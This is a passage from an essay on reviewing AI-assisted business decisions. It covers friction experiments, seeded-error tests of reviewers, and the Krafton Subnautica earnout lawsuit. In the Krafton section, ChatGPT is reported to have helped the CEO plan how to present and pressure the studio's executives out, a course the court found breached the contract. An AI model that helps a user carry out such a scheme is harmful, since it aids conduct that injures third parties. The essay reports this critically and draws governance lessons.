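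A company can hold people accountable for results only once it knows the results. The forecasters received accuracy scores about three times a month, but a board may wait five years to learn whether an acquisition succeeded, and by then the sponsor may have left. A company can get some of the benefit by asking for forecasts it can check within months, such as the supplier's sales next year, and recording them next to the reasons.

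### Newer studies with generative AI

Recent experiments have mostly tested warnings and "friction", meaning small obstacles that slow people down before they accept an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people worked on logic questions and numerical estimates from images. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but in general none made people better at telling good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the model.

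A field experiment on business documents had a better result. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 research staff at the consultancy Accenture wrote two executive summaries from ChatGPT output, using a tool that added friction to make them notice errors. *With Generative AI, Overconfidence Is a Vice*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article apparently about the same experiment, reports that friction can increase accuracy without significantly lengthening the task. A tool that points reviewers towards likely errors may help more than one that only slows them down, which could explain why the two experiments had different results.

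Neither experiment made people justify their decisions to anyone. No published study seems to have tested whether having to do so improves how people use generative AI in business analysis, so the case for documented challenge still depends on the older studies.

### Complete forms and absent scrutiny

Documented challenge is most likely to fail because everyone completes the forms and nobody examines the paper. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* calls such oversight "procedural theater". Generative AI makes this easier, because a challenger can ask a chatbot for eight objections and the paper's authors can ask another for eight answers. The record will look thorough, although nobody has opened the contract. Gaskell notes in *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions* that deferring to AI can be a way of avoiding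 blame, so some people may welcome this.

Reading more records will not reveal the problem, so the company has to test the process. The most direct test uses seeded errors:

1. Someone outside the review takes an old paper that the reviewers have not seen, along with its source documents, and plants errors in it. These should include false facts, wrong calculations, weak inferences and omissions.
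2. That person keeps a list of the errors and gives the paper to the reviewers as ordinary work.
3. The company counts how many errors the reviewers find, separately for each kind, and how many correct claims they query.

Planting the errors in an old paper keeps them out of real decisions. Ten errors are too few to estimate the reviewers' detection rate precisely. If reviewers find seven of ten, the 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 93 percent. If they find 28 of 40, spread over several papers, it runs from about 53 to 83 percent.

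The test also gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. If reviewers find a share d of the planted errors and n real ones, the paper originally contained about n / d real errors. For example, if they find 70 percent of the planted errors and four real ones, the paper contained about 4 / 0.7 = 5.7 real errors, so about two probably remain. The estimate is too low if the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones, which is likely for omissions. Companies should also repeat the test, because a reviewer who is alert in the first month may have grown used to the AI system's style by the tenth.

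A second test is to count how often challenges change a decision, as with red-team reviews. If challenges should change the decision on about one paper in four, ten papers in a row without a change would occur only about 6 percent of the time. But authors who expect a tough challenger may fix their mistakes beforehand, which also lowers the count. A company that turned the count into a target would get many trivial changes. The count is best read together with the results for seeded errors, because a process that changes no decisions and misses most seeded errors is not working.

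The third test compares forecasts in old records with what happened. One forecast proves little, since an event with a 30 percent chance should still happen three times in ten. After 50 or so forecasts, the company can see whether events its teams called 90 percent likely happened about nine times in ten, and whether the challengers' forecasts were better than the authors'. The comparison leaves out plans the board rejected, so it cannot show how many good ones a harsh challenger stopped.

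### The Krafton case

A company that keeps full records also has to consider who else might read them. The clearest recent example is *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided on 16 March (Will, 2026).

The South Korean games company Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the studio that made *Subnautica*, in 2021. It paid $500 million and promised up to $250 million more, called an earnout, if the studio's revenue was high enough. The contract left the two founders and Ted Gill, later the studio's chief executive, in control of its operations, and Krafton could dismiss them only for narrowly defined causes. In May 2025 Krafton's finance team projected in its base case that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would trigger an earnout payment of $191.8 million.

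Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, thought the contract was a bad deal and began to consider dismissing the three. On 2 June, Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned Kim on Slack that the earnout would probably still be payable after a dismissal for cause, and that Krafton would risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which answered that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel".

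Kim accepted neither answer. At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim formed a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When Kim asked what to do if negotiations failed, ChatGPT recommended presenting the dispute as one about quality and fans' trust, securing the rights to publish the game, preparing material for a legal defence and combining pressure with incentives. Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On 1 July, Krafton dismissed all three executives, saying they intended to release the game too early.

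The court held that Krafton had breached the contract. It reinstated Gill, extended the earnout period, and left any damages to a second phase, but the parties settled before damages were decided. 문 (2026) reports in *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* that Krafton announced the end of the suit on 1 July 2026 without disclosing the terms. Wilson reports in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit* that Gill left again as part of the settlement and that the developers will receive larger bonuses.

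ChatGPT's first answer was much the same as Park's, and both look sound in hindsight. The failure came when Kim stopped asking "Can we avoid paying?" and asked "How do we win if they refuse a deal?", which ChatGPT also helped with. A rule for unresolved objections would have been more useful than a fact-check of the strategy, which would have found few errors. Under such a rule, Park's warning would have required a written answer and, if that didn't satisfy Park, would have gone to Krafton's directors. They might still have backed Kim, but they would have known the risks.

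### Full records and legal exposure

Kim admitted at trial to deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the earnout. The conversation still figured in the case because Kim had complained about ChatGPT's answer in a Slack message to Park and had shared the strategy with Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Both documents became exhibits, and Kim's testimony confirmed the rest.

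Three lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown draw practical lessons from this. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, warn that an opponent in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a company's conversations with AI, that legal privilege may not protect them, and that deleting them may make things worse. They recommend an appropriate retention policy. (They also write that Krafton's legal team warned Kim about the earnout, whereas the opinion attributes the warning to Park.)

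This gives managers a reason to write less down. A written record that the board considered and rejected an objection will look very bad for the board in court if the objection turns out to be right. Staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read their objections may also soften them or make them by telephone, so the directors lose the candour the process was meant to produce.

But a thin record also has risks. Directors in Delaware, Britain and Australia may have to show how they informed themselves, and a record of a serious objection and a reasoned answer is good evidence that they did. Without it, they must rely on memory, while the other side can use whatever emails and chat messages have survived. The record harms a company most when it shows a warning that nobody answered, and the challenge process exists to prevent warnings from going unanswered.

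To reduce its legal exposure, a company can keep the final outputs that support material claims and delete exploratory chats on a fixed schedule, as long as it suspends all deletion once a lawsuit is reasonably likely. Staff who need legal advice should ask a lawyer, and the record can note that the board received advice without repeating it. Objections should address evidence rather than motives. "The termination clause contradicts page 9" is easier to defend in court than "strategy is hiding the bad news", and the authors can also answer it.
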